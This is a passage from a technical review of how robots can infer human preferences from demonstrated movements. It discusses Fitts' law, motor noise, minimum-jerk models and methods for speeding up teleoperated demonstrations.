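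If the learner assumes the quicker arm but the person has the slower one, it infers a tolerance of 10 mm when the person would have accepted anything within 50 mm. It will then count a cup 30 mm off centre as a failure. The opposite mistake makes the inferred tolerance five times too loose, which could put a cup over the edge of a narrow shelf. Under either assumption, a cup that lands 8 mm to the left is within tolerance, so the miss is not evidence that the person wanted it there.

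An error in a also matters. If a were 0.25 seconds instead of 0.1, the tolerance for the quicker arm would be 43 mm instead of 20. It is safer to estimate a and b together, from the same person using the same controls, than to treat a as a simple delay before the movement starts and use a standard figure for it. Guiard and Olafsdottir (2011), in *On the Measurement of Movement Difficulty*, argue against interpreting a at all, because no movement has zero difficulty.

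The formula also assumes that the person was hurrying. *On the Principled Description of Human Movements* (2015) explains that Fitts' law gives the shortest time in which a person can reach a target, given how often they are willing to miss. People who have time to spare, or who care less about the result, may take longer, so the calculated W is the strictest aim consistent with the movement. The person with the quicker arm may have wanted the cup within a 20 mm zone, or may have accepted 100 mm and taken their time.

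More recordings help because they show how widely the landings scatter. Researchers often replace the target's width in Fitts' law with the width of the zone that contains 96 per cent of the landings, which is about 4.1 standard deviations wide. A zone of 20 mm corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 mm, and a zone of 100 mm to about 24 mm. Recordings of ten cups being placed would normally be enough to tell these apart. But Fitts noted that people may be more precise than a task requires, so a small scatter doesn't prove that the person needed to be that precise.

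The course of a movement also contains information that its duration does not. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) describes earlier work that used inverse optimal control to predict which target a user was moving the mouse towards. How precisely the user wanted to hit that target is a separate question.

### When the controls are slow

Many robots learn from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot through a joystick, a headset or a similar device. These controls can limit a person's speed far more than their own arms do. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *SPEEDTUNING* that an operator using one common system needs over 15 seconds to cut a piece of tape and stick it to a box, and over 22 seconds to put a shoe on a foot. People can do either task in under 5 seconds with their own hands.

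Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DemoSpeedup*, observed that even operators with over 100 hours of experience could not work as fluently through a robot as by hand. They blame a restricted view, the lack of touch, equipment delays and differences between a robot's body and a person's.

A robot trained by behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's slow pace. Speeding up the whole recording by the same factor works poorly, because some parts need to be done slowly. Engineers therefore need a rule for deciding which parts the robot can do faster.

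DemoSpeedup speeds up recorded demonstrations according to how much the operators' actions vary. Guo and colleagues first train a policy, a program that chooses the robot's actions, on the original recordings, then draw many possible actions from it for each moment. They assume that the task requires precision where these actions are nearly alike and that the operator was moving casually where they differ, so they speed up the casual stretches more. Finally, they train a new policy on the shortened recordings.

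Across eleven simulated tasks with a standard cloning method, DemoSpeedup made the robot 2.1 times as fast and raised average success from 77 to 82 per cent. In one task, the robot passed a cube between two grippers. Speeding up the recordings uniformly by a factor of three reduced success on this task from 72 to 47 per cent, while DemoSpeedup was about as fast and succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. With DemoSpeedup, a real robot sorted bottles in 20 seconds instead of 57, and successes rose from 29 to 31 out of 40. It detached a wire from a toy bomb in 26 seconds instead of 42, but successes fell from 7 to 6 out of 27.

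*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) slows the robot down where the path is geometrically complicated and where the gripper opens or closes, and runs the rest fast. Across five simulated tasks, the average speed-up was 2.8 times, and the average success rate stayed at 90 per cent. When the robot ran everything faster, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time. The speed-up ranged from 4 times the demonstrated speed for lifting an object to 1.2 times for a task that demanded high precision.

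On real robots, SAIL ran at 1.8 to 3.3 times the demonstrated speed in seven tasks. Success ranged from three attempts in ten at folding cloth to ten in ten at a baking task. It succeeded more often than the uniformly fast robot in every task except wiping a board, which requires the robot to keep pressing on a surface. Speed can also change the physics of a task. In simulation, a fast arm sometimes threw a can out of its workspace.

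SpeedTuning uses trial and error to find which parts of a task a robot can do faster. Yuan and colleagues keep the copied policy fixed and train a second one to choose only the speed, rewarding it for finishing the task and for going fast. In six tasks, half of them on real robots, the robot became more than 2.4 times as fast. They describe the success rate as adequate, and slightly lower on the real robots, where they stopped training early. In a task that involved pouring almonds, the robot learned to open the lid and pick up the can quickly, slow down to pour, and speed up again to put the can back.

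These results are good evidence that the tasks did not require most of the slowness in the recordings. They are weaker evidence of what the operators wanted, because success means only that the almonds are in the container or the bottles in the right box. Carrying a bowl of hot soup across a room would be a harder test of the rules. Operators can take many paths, so DemoSpeedup might treat the carrying as casual and speed it up. SAIL might speed it up too, because the path is simple and the gripper stays closed. SpeedTuning would learn to go slowly only if its designers had counted spilled soup as a failure.

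### Slowness on purpose

People sometimes want a robot to go slowly, and researchers have tried to learn this preference directly. In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023), a person guides a robot arm by hand around an obstacle and shows in a separate demonstration how fast it should go. The learner infers one reward for the path and another for the speed, and the speed reward can be different near the obstacle than farther away.

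Planning path and speed separately avoids two unwanted effects of planning them together. A reward for speed makes the robot take longer paths, and a reward for being in a particular region makes it slow down there to collect more reward. A learner that used the second kind of reward to interpret a person could wrongly infer, when their hand slows down near a small target, that they like having it there.

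In a study by Avaei and colleagues with 14 people, most chose a steady medium speed, but at least one wanted the robot to go slower near the obstacle and at least one wanted it to go faster. During the speed demonstrations the arm could move only along a straight line. This removed the bends and most of the steering, so people probably chose their speed more freely than in an ordinary demonstration. Avaei and colleagues still treat the demonstrated speed as the preferred speed, so someone who can't push a robot arm quickly will appear to prefer slow robots.

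To show that slowness is deliberate, an experiment has to change the reason for moving slowly while keeping the physical demands the same. *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties* (Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues, 2021) came close to this. Fifteen people moved plastic glasses between a table and some shelves. Some glasses were full to the brim with water and others held only coins and screws, but the researchers matched their weights. People consistently took longer to move the glasses filled with water. A computer could reliably detect from the movement whether a glass was full of water, but not whether it was heavy or light.

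In a follow-up, *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties*, Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues (2021) tested a similar program on eleven new people, using a robot's camera. When the glasses had to travel further and around obstacles, the program classified 81 per cent of movements correctly. For unobstructed movements of about 40 cm, it recognised only 2.5 per cent of the careful ones, and neither the duration nor the shape of the speed profile differed significantly between full and dry glasses. People may not have taken special care over such an easy movement, or their care may show in something other than speed, such as where they look. The cup in the running example travels only 30 cm, so its speed may not show whether it is full.

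The way speed changes during a movement can sometimes distinguish the reasons behind it when the duration cannot. Gigliotti, Sampaio and colleagues (2020), in *The combined effects of motor and social goals on the kinematics*, had people place a wooden object on a small or a large circle, where either they or a partner would pick it up next. Slowing down took up 59.5 per cent of the placing movement with the small circle, compared with 57.7 per cent with the large one, but the top speed did not change significantly. When the partner would pick up the object, the top speed was about 28 mm per second lower, but the share of time spent slowing down stayed the same.

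Both differences are only about a third as large as the ordinary spread between movements, so they would show up in averages but not in a single demonstration. They also cannot always separate what a demonstrator wants from what their body allows. According to Lastrico and colleagues, careful movements also typically have a long slowing-down phase, so a full glass and a small target can produce the same pattern.

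Someone trying not to wake a sleeping child will slow down even for large, easy targets, which Fitts' law does not explain. If keeping quiet adds the same time to every movement, a learner that already has the person's a and b can detect the extra time. But if the learner has to estimate a and b from these recordings, the timings of a person who takes twice as long over everything will look just like those of a person with a slower arm who is hurrying. Both numbers double, so a b of 0.15 seconds per bit becomes 0.30.

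A recording of the same person on another occasion would show whether their arm limited their speed. If they set the cup down in 0.7 seconds when the child is out and 1.4 seconds when the child is asleep, with equal precision, their arm was not the reason for the slower pace. For the soup, the comparison would be a bowl of the same weight with nothing in it to spill.

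## Motor noise and what it is mistaken for

Fitts' law predicts how much a person has to slow down to hit a small target, but it doesn't explain why fast movements miss. The usual explanation is signal-dependent noise, random error in movement that grows with the strength of the motor command. The firing rate of the nerve cells that drive the muscles varies randomly by roughly 10 to 25 per cent of its average, so doubling the strength of a command about doubles the random variation.

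Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert worked out the consequences of signal-dependent noise in 1998. Moving faster requires stronger commands, which add more noise and make the hand's final position more variable. If the noise were the same for weak and strong commands, it would accumulate during a movement, and people would be most accurate when they moved as fast as they could. With signal-dependent noise, scatter can only be reduced so far in a given time, so each tolerance has a shortest time in which a person can meet it. Harris and Wolpert proposed that people take this shortest time, and their simulated arm reproduced Fitts' law.

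Takeda, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation of Fitts' law in Reaching Movement based on Human Arm Dynamics*, explain the law by noise in the torque at the joints. Making the same movement in half the time takes about four times the torque. The noise in the torque also quadruples, but it acts for only half as long, so the error in the hand's final position doubles. When eleven people made 15 cm reaches at different speeds, the predicted and measured errors typically differed by about 4 mm. In this model, a noisier arm has a larger b in Fitts' law, so b is partly a measure of a person's noise. The derivation leaves out corrections people make during the movement.

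### Variation that begins before the movement

Motor noise may not fully explain why people move more slowly to smaller targets. Al Borno, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling*, simulated an arm with 47 muscles and no motor noise. They used a partly random search to find muscle commands that would bring the hand to a target 15 cm away. The movement times still followed Fitts' law as the target shrank from 16 cm to 1.4 cm. A small target rules out many fast plans, so the search more often settled on a slow one.

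Al Borno and colleagues also recorded activity in a monkey's motor cortex before each reach. Reaches to large targets took 461 milliseconds on average, and reaches to small ones took 661. The activity before the movement accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in duration for small targets, a larger share than for large ones. From this, they estimate that variability in planning could account for more than three quarters of the 200-millisecond difference. The estimate is rough, because it compares the spread of durations around one average with the difference between two averages. They acknowledge that they have no causal evidence from the brain and that motor noise probably also contributes.

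If planning does contribute, a demonstrator may be slow without wanting to be and without having reached the limit of their arm. They haven't yet found a faster way to make the movement, and with practice they might.

### Errors that remain when the stakes are high

The Boltzmann-rational model instead explains errors as choices that lose some reward. Suppose we apply it to a person with an unsteady hand who is pressing keys 10 mm wide. They aim at the centre of one key, and their presses scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The key's edges are one standard deviation from its centre, so about 68 per cent of presses hit it and 16 per cent fall on each side.

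A Boltzmann learner treats the key and its two neighbours as three options. The odds of one option against another are exp(β × the difference in reward), so the learner works backwards:

difference in reward = ln(0.683 ÷ 0.159) ÷ β, or about 1.5/β

This calculation doesn't depend on what the keys do. Even if a wrong press destroys a year's work, the learner infers that it is only 1.5/β worse than the right one. If the key on the left saves a file and the key on the right deletes it, the learner infers that the person is indifferent between saving and deleting, because each key gets 16 per cent of the presses.

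Adjusting β replaces one error with another, because the learner then treats the person's unsteady finger as poor judgement. Suppose the learner is given the fact that a wrong press loses 1,000 points. To account for so many wrong presses, β has to be about 0.0015. With that value, the learner predicts that the same person, choosing between two drinks when one is worth 100 points more, will take the better one only 54 per cent of the time.

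The two models also make different predictions when the stakes rise. With β at 1, a Boltzmann-rational person presses a wrong key 32 per cent of the time if the difference in reward is 1.5 points, 1.3 per cent if it is 5 points, and about once in 11,000 presses if it is 10 points. A person with motor noise presses a wrong key 32 per cent of the time in all three cases, as long as they move the same way each time.

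People can slow down when a mistake would be serious. In one experiment in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements* (Dean, Wu and Maloney, 2007), the reward for hitting a target fell steadily to zero as time passed, so people had to balance the risk of missing against the reward they lost by taking longer. The performance of 13 of the 16 participants was indistinguishable from the best possible.

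A learner can therefore use the pace a person chooses to judge how much a mistake matters to them. The table below assumes that the scatter halves when the time doubles, as in the model of Takeda and colleagues, and that the person slows down until avoiding more mistakes would no longer be worth the extra time. The last column shows how serious a mistake must be, in seconds of delay, for each pace to be the person's best choice.

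| Time per press | Scatter (standard deviation) | Presses on the right key | Difference in reward inferred by a Boltzmann learner | Cost of a wrong press, worked out from the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 5 mm | 68% | 1.5/β | 0.8 s |
| 0.8 s | 2.5 mm | 95% | 3.7/β | 3.7 s |
| 1.2 s | 1.7 mm | 99.7% | 6.6/β | 45 s |

From the top row to the bottom, the penalty for a wrong press rises about 55-fold, but the difference the Boltzmann learner infers rises only 4.5-fold. The better estimate requires knowing how the person's scatter changes with speed, which a learner could measure on tasks with known goals. It also requires the person to have been free to slow down. A pianist keeping up with an orchestra can't take longer over the difficult notes, however much they matter.

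### Aiming away from a penalty

People who know that their hand is unsteady also change where they aim. Suppose the right key earns one point, the key to its left earns nothing, and the key to its right loses L points. The person does best to aim to the left of centre by this distance:

offset = (scatter)² × ln(1 + L) ÷ width of the key

With a scatter (standard deviation) of 5 mm, a 10 mm key and a penalty of 5 points, the best offset is 4.5 mm, almost at the edge of the key. The person then hits the right key 51 per cent of the time, the harmless key 46 per cent and the penalised one 3 per cent. A Boltzmann learner will infer that the harmless key is nearly as good as the right one. A learner that takes the average landing point as the goal will infer that the person likes the left edge of the key.

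A person with the same wishes but a scatter of 2.5 mm would aim only 1.1 mm to the left. A machine with no scatter would have no reason to aim off centre. The cup that landed 8 mm left of the tray's centre could have the same explanation, if there was a laptop on the right.

The psychologists Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy studied this behaviour in experiments where people point quickly at a rewarded target close to a penalty area. *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* reports one such experiment, in which the penalty circle could be above, below, to the left or to the right of the target. People aimed at the centre of the target when the penalty was zero, but aimed away from the circle, whichever side it was on, when there was a penalty for hitting it. A learner could use the same comparison, because a real liking for the left-hand spot would persist after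 someone moved the laptop.

In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, adults shifted their aim further when the penalty was larger or closer to the target. Their average aim points did not differ significantly from the best ones for their degree of scatter.

Other experiments have found that people aim less well than this. In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) say there is no consensus on whether people can find their best aim point. They had 120 people look quickly at a bar where one half earned points and the other lost them. Gains and losses both grew towards the middle, and the losses were twice as large. Some participants learned where their gaze had landed and others learned their score, either after each trial or as a summary of the last 30. People who saw their score after every movement came closest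 to the best aim point and were less averse to losses. How well a demonstrator aims may therefore depend on the kind of feedback they have had.

A learner that infers the penalty from the offset will overestimate the penalty if the person keeps further away than they need to. An error in the assumed scatter also has a large effect on the estimate. In the key-press example, where the offset is 4.5 mm, a learner that assumes a scatter of 4 mm instead of 5 mm will infer a penalty of about 15 points, three times the true one.

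### Steadiness read as importance

Variation between demonstrations can mislead a learner as well. Engineers often assume that the parts of a task people do nearly the same way every time are the parts that matter. DemoSpeedup, which speeds up the more variable stretches of a recording, depends on this assumption.

In the models of movement that Schultheis and colleagues build on, people correct only the errors that affect their goal, because every correction takes effort and adds noise. Someone carrying a cup across an empty table can let it drift, but has to correct its path near the tray.

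With signal-dependent noise, however, the variation also depends on how much force the movement requires. Straub and colleagues analysed an experiment in which people tried to produce forces from 10 to 160 newtons, using a model in which the scatter is proportional to the intended response. In that model, the largest force has 16 times the scatter of the smallest, even if the person cares equally about getting both right. A learner that takes the importance of each force to be the inverse of its variance will rate the smallest as 256 times as important as the largest. Dividing each force's scatter by the force itself before comparing forces would remove this error.

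The same mistake can make a robot careless. A person pushing a stiff drawer shut may use quite different amounts of force each time, even though a slightly harder push would break the glasses inside. From these demonstrations, the robot would learn that the amount of force hardly matters.

The timing of a movement can even vary more when precision matters more. The timing of the monkey's reaches had a standard deviation of 258 milliseconds for the small targets and 234 for the large ones. A learner that took variable timing as a sign of indifference would infer that the monkey cared less about the small targets, although these required more accuracy.

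### Noise that looks like reluctance

Motor noise can also make people seem unwilling to exert themselves. Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, show why averaging over many demonstrations does not solve this. A person's average movement depends only on their cost function in the standard model with constant noise, but it also depends on the noise when the noise is signal-dependent.

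A movement made in a single step shows how. Let x be the distance to the target and u the distance the person tries to move. The movement has random error with a standard deviation of k × u, and R is the price of exertion. The expected cost is then

(x − u)² + k²u² + Ru²

The first term is the cost of stopping short, the second comes from the noise, and the third is the effort. The person does best to choose

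u = x ÷ (1 + R + k²)

R and k² appear only as a sum, so the person's average movement doesn't show how much of their undershoot comes from each. Suppose the target is 300 mm away, k is 0.1 and R is 0.002. The person lands 3.6 mm short on average. A learner that ignores the noise will estimate R as 0.012, six times the true value. A perfectly steady robot using that estimate will also stop 3.6 mm short, when it would stop only 0.6 mm short with the true R.

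In this example, the learner can work out k from the scatter of the landings. The scatter is about 30 mm, a tenth of the distance the person tried to move, so k is 0.1 and the learner can subtract k² from the sum. A longer movement is harder to analyse because the person sees and feels errors along the way and corrects some of them.

### Inferring costs from an unsteady arm

Schultheis and colleagues developed a method for these longer movements. It treats the person and the observer as having two different problems to solve.

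The person doesn't know exactly where their hand is, because their senses are noisy too. At each moment, they combine what they see and feel with what they expected from their last command to estimate the hand's position and speed. They then choose a command in proportion to that estimate. With signal-dependent noise, the best way of estimating and the best way of reacting depend on each other, so the method improves them in turn until they stop changing. If the noise were constant, one could calculate each separately.

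The observer sees the hand but not the person's sensations, estimates or motor commands. The person estimates where their hand is from everything they have sensed so far, so its next position depends on its whole earlier path. The observer therefore has to track where the person probably believes their hand is.

To test a candidate set of costs, the method calculates the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded movement if the person had those costs:

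1. Work out how a person with these costs would estimate and react.
2. Use the current guess about the person's estimate to predict both the next position of the hand and the person's next estimate. The exact prediction isn't a bell curve, because the noise multiplies an uncertain command, so the method substitutes a bell curve with the same mean and spread.
3. Find the probability of the position that the hand in fact reached.
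4. Use that position to improve the guess about the person's estimate, then repeat from step 2 for the next moment.

Multiplying the probabilities from step 3 gives the likelihood of the whole movement. The method then searches for the costs that make it largest.

Schultheis and colleagues tested this on simulated reaches with a single joint. The simulated person had three costs, one for exertion throughout the movement and two for any speed or acceleration left at the end. The error in the recovered costs, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027, but it rose to 1.766 when the learner ignored signal-dependent noise. If the logarithms are natural, the estimates were typically within about 3 per cent of the truth in the first case and wrong by a factor of nearly six in the second.

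They also tried replacing the signal-dependent noise with constant noise of the same average size. The error was then 0.702, or roughly a factor of two. This was a generous test, because a learner observing a real person wouldn't know the average noise without first knowing the costs. Getting the total amount of noise right is evidently not enough if the learner is wrong about when it occurs.

These are strong results for simulated data, where the simulated person moved exactly as the learner's model assumed. Schultheis and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets. Movements simulated with the inferred costs looked convincingly like the real ones, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so the error in the inferred costs can't be measured. In all these tests, the researchers gave the learner the noise and the dynamics.

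The method also requires costs that grow with the square of the error, so a miss to the left is as bad as an equal miss to the right. It therefore can't represent the extra cost of hitting a laptop on one side of the tray. If people aimed left to avoid the laptop, the method could only approximate this by moving the target to the left.

Karg and colleagues drop the assumption that the learner knows how large the noise is. Their method alternates between estimating the costs and estimating the noise until the simulated movements have the same average and spread as the recorded ones. It still requires knowing the dynamics and which kinds of noise are present. Matching the recordings also doesn't guarantee that the estimated costs are the true ones, since different combinations of costs and noise might match equally well.

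### Needing the light and liking it

Sensory noise can also look like a preference. A person who carries a needle to the window before threading it may have no preference for the window, and go there only because they can't see the needle's eye anywhere else.

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, simulated a similar case. The simulated person had to reach a target in a dark room with a light on one side, and became less certain of their own position the further they were from the light. They first went towards the light to find out where they were, and then to the target, although the true reward included nothing for being near the light.

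The learner that modelled the person's uncertainty correctly attributed the detour to poor sight. The comparison method, which was related to the Boltzmann-rational model and did not model the senses, inferred that the person liked that side of the room. Both methods found the right target. But a robot with good sensors that used the comparison method's reward would still make the detour, even though it did not need the light.

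The improved method also handles arms with two joints, whose dynamics aren't linear, and it estimates the noise together with the costs. Straub and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated people, who each had different costs and noise and made 50 reaches. The median error was 11 per cent of the true value, against 93 per cent for the comparison method. In a simulated navigation task, the median errors were 31 and 199 per cent. The researchers still had to supply the form of the dynamics and of the noise, and they doubt that the method will work when it has many unknown quantities to estimate.

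People's expectations can be just as hard to separate from what they want. In their later work on inverse decision-making, Straub and colleagues consider someone who keeps stopping short of a target. They may dislike overshooting, or they may wrongly believe that targets tend to be near. With data from only one level of visibility, the two explanations fit almost equally well.

Making the target harder to see on some trials helps separate a mistaken expectation from a dislike of overshooting, because people rely more on their expectations when they can't see clearly, while the dislike stays the same. The simulated test used a closely related case, separating a mistaken expectation from a wish to save effort. The learner could estimate both well from 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility, but from 90 trials at a single level, its estimates were less certain and harder to tell apart.

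The same researchers then applied the method to recordings of real people. One person, who threw bean bags at targets 0.9 to 3.4 metres away, tended to overshoot near targets and undershoot distant ones. In the model, this came from an expectation that targets would be at about the average distance. A cost function that treated overshooting and undershooting differently fitted this person's throws slightly better than the alternatives. For a second person, who slid a simulated puck, the researchers could not tell from the data which cost function was right. For a third, who produced forces, the inferred expectation changed greatly with the assumed cost function.

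## Smooth movements and the minimum-jerk model

People vary their speed even when they have no small target to hit and nothing to avoid. In a simple reach, the hand starts gently, moves fastest about halfway and stops gently, so its speed over time follows a bell-shaped curve. A learner that doesn't model this shape has to attribute every change of speed to something the person wants.

The best-known formula for the bell-shaped speed curve of a hand movement is the minimum-jerk model, which Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan published in 1985. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and bus passengers feel it as a lurch when the driver brakes suddenly. According to the model, the hand moves in the way that minimizes the squared jerk added up over the whole movement.

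### Deriving the speed of the hand

Let x0 be the starting position, D the distance to the target, T the duration, and s the fraction of the duration that has passed. The hand has no speed and no acceleration at either end. The formula then follows in four steps:

1. If a movement has the smallest possible total, no slight change to it can reduce the total. Engelbrecht (2001), in *Minimum Principles in Motor Control*, gives the general equation for this condition, the Euler–Poisson equation. For squared jerk, it requires the sixth derivative of position to be zero. (Speed is the first derivative, acceleration the second and jerk the third.)
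2. A position whose sixth derivative is zero is a polynomial in s with no power above the fifth, so it has six unknown coefficients.
3. At the start, the position is x0, and the speed and acceleration are zero. This makes the constant term x0 and removes the terms in s and s², which leaves D × (as³ + bs⁴ + cs⁵).
4. At the end, the hand has covered the distance D, so a + b + c = 1. Its speed is zero, so 3a + 4b + 5c = 0, and its acceleration is zero, so 6a + 12b + 20c = 0. The only solution is a = 10, b = −15 and c = 6.

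The position and speed are therefore

x(t) = x0 + D × (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), with s = t/T

speed = (D/T) × 30s²(1 − s)²

Speed peaks at s = ½, at 30/16, or 1.875, times the mean. If a person moves the cup 300 mm in 0.6 seconds, the mean speed is 0.5 metres per second and the peak is about 0.94.

The model predicts the bell shape of the speed curve but not how long the movement takes. For a movement of distance D and duration T, the total squared jerk is 720 × D² ÷ T⁵, so doubling the duration divides it by 32. A person who cared only about minimizing jerk would therefore move as slowly as possible. Something else has to set the duration, such as Fitts' law or the person's wish to go slowly.

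### Mistaking the bell for a preference

Suppose a learner assumes that people move through each place at the speed they like best there. In the cup demonstration, the hand moves at 0.53 metres per second when it is 31 mm from the start, at 0.94 in the middle and at 0.53 again when it is 31 mm from the tray. The learner would infer that the person prefers to move slowly near both ends of the path and fast in the middle.

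Moving the tray would expose the mistake. If the tray is now 600 mm away and the movement takes 0.9 seconds, the hand passes the tray's old position at its top speed of 1.25 metres per second, where the learner had inferred that the person wanted to be almost still. If all the demonstrations use the same start and tray position, they contain no evidence against this inference, and a robot that later carries things across that table will slow down unnecessarily in two places.

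A learner can instead subtract the speed that the model predicts and infer what the person wants only from the difference. For example, if a laptop sits beside the middle of the path, the person might carry the cup past it at 0.70 metres per second. This may still be the fastest part of the movement, so a learner using the raw speeds could infer that the person likes hurrying past the laptop. After subtraction, the hand is 0.24 metres per second slower than predicted at that point, which suggests caution.

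*The dissociable effects of reward on sequential motor behavior* measures how far the finger's speed in each trial departs from the minimum-jerk prediction. The study first rescales the recorded and predicted speed profiles, so the result reflects the shape of the movement more than its overall pace.

Subtraction is most useful if the same bell-shaped speed profile fits different people and different controls. Patwardhan, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control*, tested this with 13 people, three of whom had a limb difference. Participants moved a cursor either by sliding a handle across a tablet, which those with a limb difference held with a prosthesis, or by flexing forearm muscles imaged by an ultrasound probe. The speed profiles were bell-shaped in every condition, even when participants could not see the cursor and landed less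 accurately. Three participants are too few to show how much the profile varies among people with a limb difference, but its shape evidently doesn't depend on having an intact arm.

### When the remainder misleads

The model's prediction is slightly wrong even for ordinary reaches. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, found that people spent 42 per cent of a pointing movement speeding up, instead of the predicted 50 per cent. In the reach for the cup, speed would peak at 0.25 seconds instead of 0.30. A learner that subtracts a symmetrical bell-shaped speed curve will therefore infer that nearly everyone is being careful at the end.

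This error is large compared with the effects a learner might hope to detect. In the experiment where people placed an object on a small or a large circle, the share of time spent slowing down differed by 1.8 percentage points between the two circles, while the symmetrical bell is wrong by about 8 points. It would be better to subtract an average of the person's own reaches in a task where they had no reason to be careful.

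The formula also assumes one straight movement from rest to rest. Someone carrying a cup around a bottle slows down at the bend, as the two-thirds power law predicts, and subtracting a single bell-shaped speed curve leaves that slowing in the remainder. The model can include a via point, a place the hand must pass through, and Katayama (2025), in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*, notes that it reproduces such movements. But the learner needs to know where the via point is. If it takes that location from the recording, it treats the distance the person kept from the bottle as given, when that distance may be what the person cared about.

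Correcting a movement midway causes a different error. *Submovement Composition of Head Movement* describes earlier research in which people changed course partway through a limb movement. Their speed looked like several overlapping bells, one for each submovement. Suppose a person's first submovement carries the cup 270 mm in 0.5 seconds, and a second, from 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, covers the remaining 30 mm. At 0.5 seconds, the hand is moving at 0.15 metres per second, while a single bell lasting 0.7 seconds predicts 0.54. The learner would mistake the slow approach to the tray for great care, when the person had fallen short and was correcting. Earlier studies also found that people recovering from a stroke made fewer and longer submovements as they improved, so the number of corrections depends partly on physical condition.

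### Smoothness that nobody need want

The success of the formula doesn't show that people want their movements to be smooth. Engelbrecht compares such models with Hamilton's principle in physics, which describes the path of a falling stone as one that minimises or maximises a certain total. The principle gives the right path, although the stone has no preferences. Hogan took a similar view of minimum-jerk movement in 1984, calling such theories of behaviour "a distillation of its essence" and not an account of its cause.

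Some later theories have just as weak a connection to motives. One, proposed in 1989, holds that people minimise changes in joint torque. According to Engelbrecht, the researchers had first tried energy, torque and time. They chose torque change because it fitted the data, and only afterwards suggested that it might reduce wear on muscles and joints.

A smooth movement also isn't necessarily careful. In a 300 mm minimum-jerk movement lasting 0.6 seconds, the cup's acceleration peaks at 4.8 metres per second squared, about half that of gravity, which is enough to tilt the surface of the tea by about 26 degrees even before it starts to slosh. If the movement takes 1.2 seconds, the tilt is about 7 degrees. Both movements have the same bell-shaped speed profile, so the evidence that the person didn't want to spill is in the duration, which the model doesn't explain.

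### Rival criteria for the same movement

Researchers have proposed many other quantities that people might minimise, including changes in joint torque, the energy spent on moving, and the scatter of the hand's final position, which Harris and Wolpert use to explain Fitts' law. Katayama added changes in muscle stress. Berret and colleagues point out that minimising jerk, torque change or endpoint scatter predicts nearly straight paths and bell-shaped speed profiles when people reach across a horizontal surface.

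When a cup slides along a frictionless rail, the force on it is its mass times its acceleration, so the rate at which the force changes is its mass times its jerk. Theories that minimise jerk and theories that minimise the rate of change of force therefore predict exactly the same movement. In a real arm, the joints pull on one another and gravity acts on them, so the predictions differ, but often by less than the variation between one reach and the next. Minimising endpoint scatter also favours gentle movements, because strong motor commands add noise.

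Minimising energy is an exception, because it does not produce a smooth movement on the rail. The work done in speeding the cup up and stopping it depends on its highest speed, so the way to cover the distance in the given time with the least work is to jolt the cup to a constant 0.5 metres per second and stop it abruptly. This takes less than a third of the work of the minimum-jerk movement. *The Inactivation Principle* proposes that arm movements minimise this kind of work. If people do save energy, they must also have some reason or need to avoid jolts.

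Berret and colleagues looked for a task in which the criteria would predict different movements. They asked 20 people to look at a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, close their eyes and quickly touch it at any height. Each person made 20 movements from each of five starting postures. Because people chose the height themselves, it was a further clue to what they were minimising.

The researchers then searched for the mixture of eight candidate costs that best reproduced each person's average movements. For each mixture, a program calculated the movement that minimized the total cost and compared it with the recorded one. On average, energy made up about 40 per cent of the total cost and smoothness at the joints about 35 per cent.

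Neither cost was enough by itself. Minimising joint acceleration predicted the height of the touch to within about 5 cm, but the predicted hand path curved the wrong way from some postures. Minimising energy made the path curve too much in the other direction. A fixed mixture of the two reproduced the curves, but its predicted height was off by about 8 cm. For two people who touched the bar in widely varying places, though, the method found no energy cost and reproduced their movements poorly.

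Mixtures of costs don't always help this much. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, the average error relative to the recorded hand paths was 5.5 cm for a mixture and 6.2 cm for a single cost based on the arm's motion. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Costs that change during the movement

In 2026, Mehrdad and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 15 people from the bar experiment. They used seven candidate costs and let the weight of each change during the movement. They fitted these weights separately for each person and posture, then for each person across all postures, and finally for everyone together. The table gives the average error in predicted joint angles, in degrees. The baseline uses the earlier fixed weights, although Berret and colleagues originally reported their errors in centimetres.

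| Weights | Published overall error | Average of the five posture results |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed during the movement (baseline) | 15.44 | 15.7 |
| Changing, fitted per person and posture | 9.59 | 9.7 |
| Changing, fitted per person | 11.17 | 12.5 |
| Changing, shared by everyone | 11.17 | 12.5 |

The two published figures of 11.17 are probably a copying mistake. They are identical for both joints and overall, and they also match the result for the fifth posture in the per-person-and-posture fit. The posture results average 12.5 in both cases. Mehrdad and colleagues report that the shared weights reduce the error by about 27 per cent, but the reduction calculated from the posture results is about 20 per cent.

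The corrected figures still support part of their conclusion. Weights shared by everyone did about as well as weights fitted to each person, so the 15 people seem to move in much the same way. If so, a learner could use one standard body model for new people. Fitting the starting posture separately mattered more, reducing the error by almost three degrees.

An error of 12.5 degrees is still large. At the shoulder, it would move the fingertip of a 60 cm arm by 13 cm. Part of the error arises because people could choose how high to touch, so a reach to a fixed tray should be easier to predict. But a learner that subtracts the model's prediction from a recorded movement could easily mistake the model's errors for the demonstrator's wishes.

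### Better fits and better explanations

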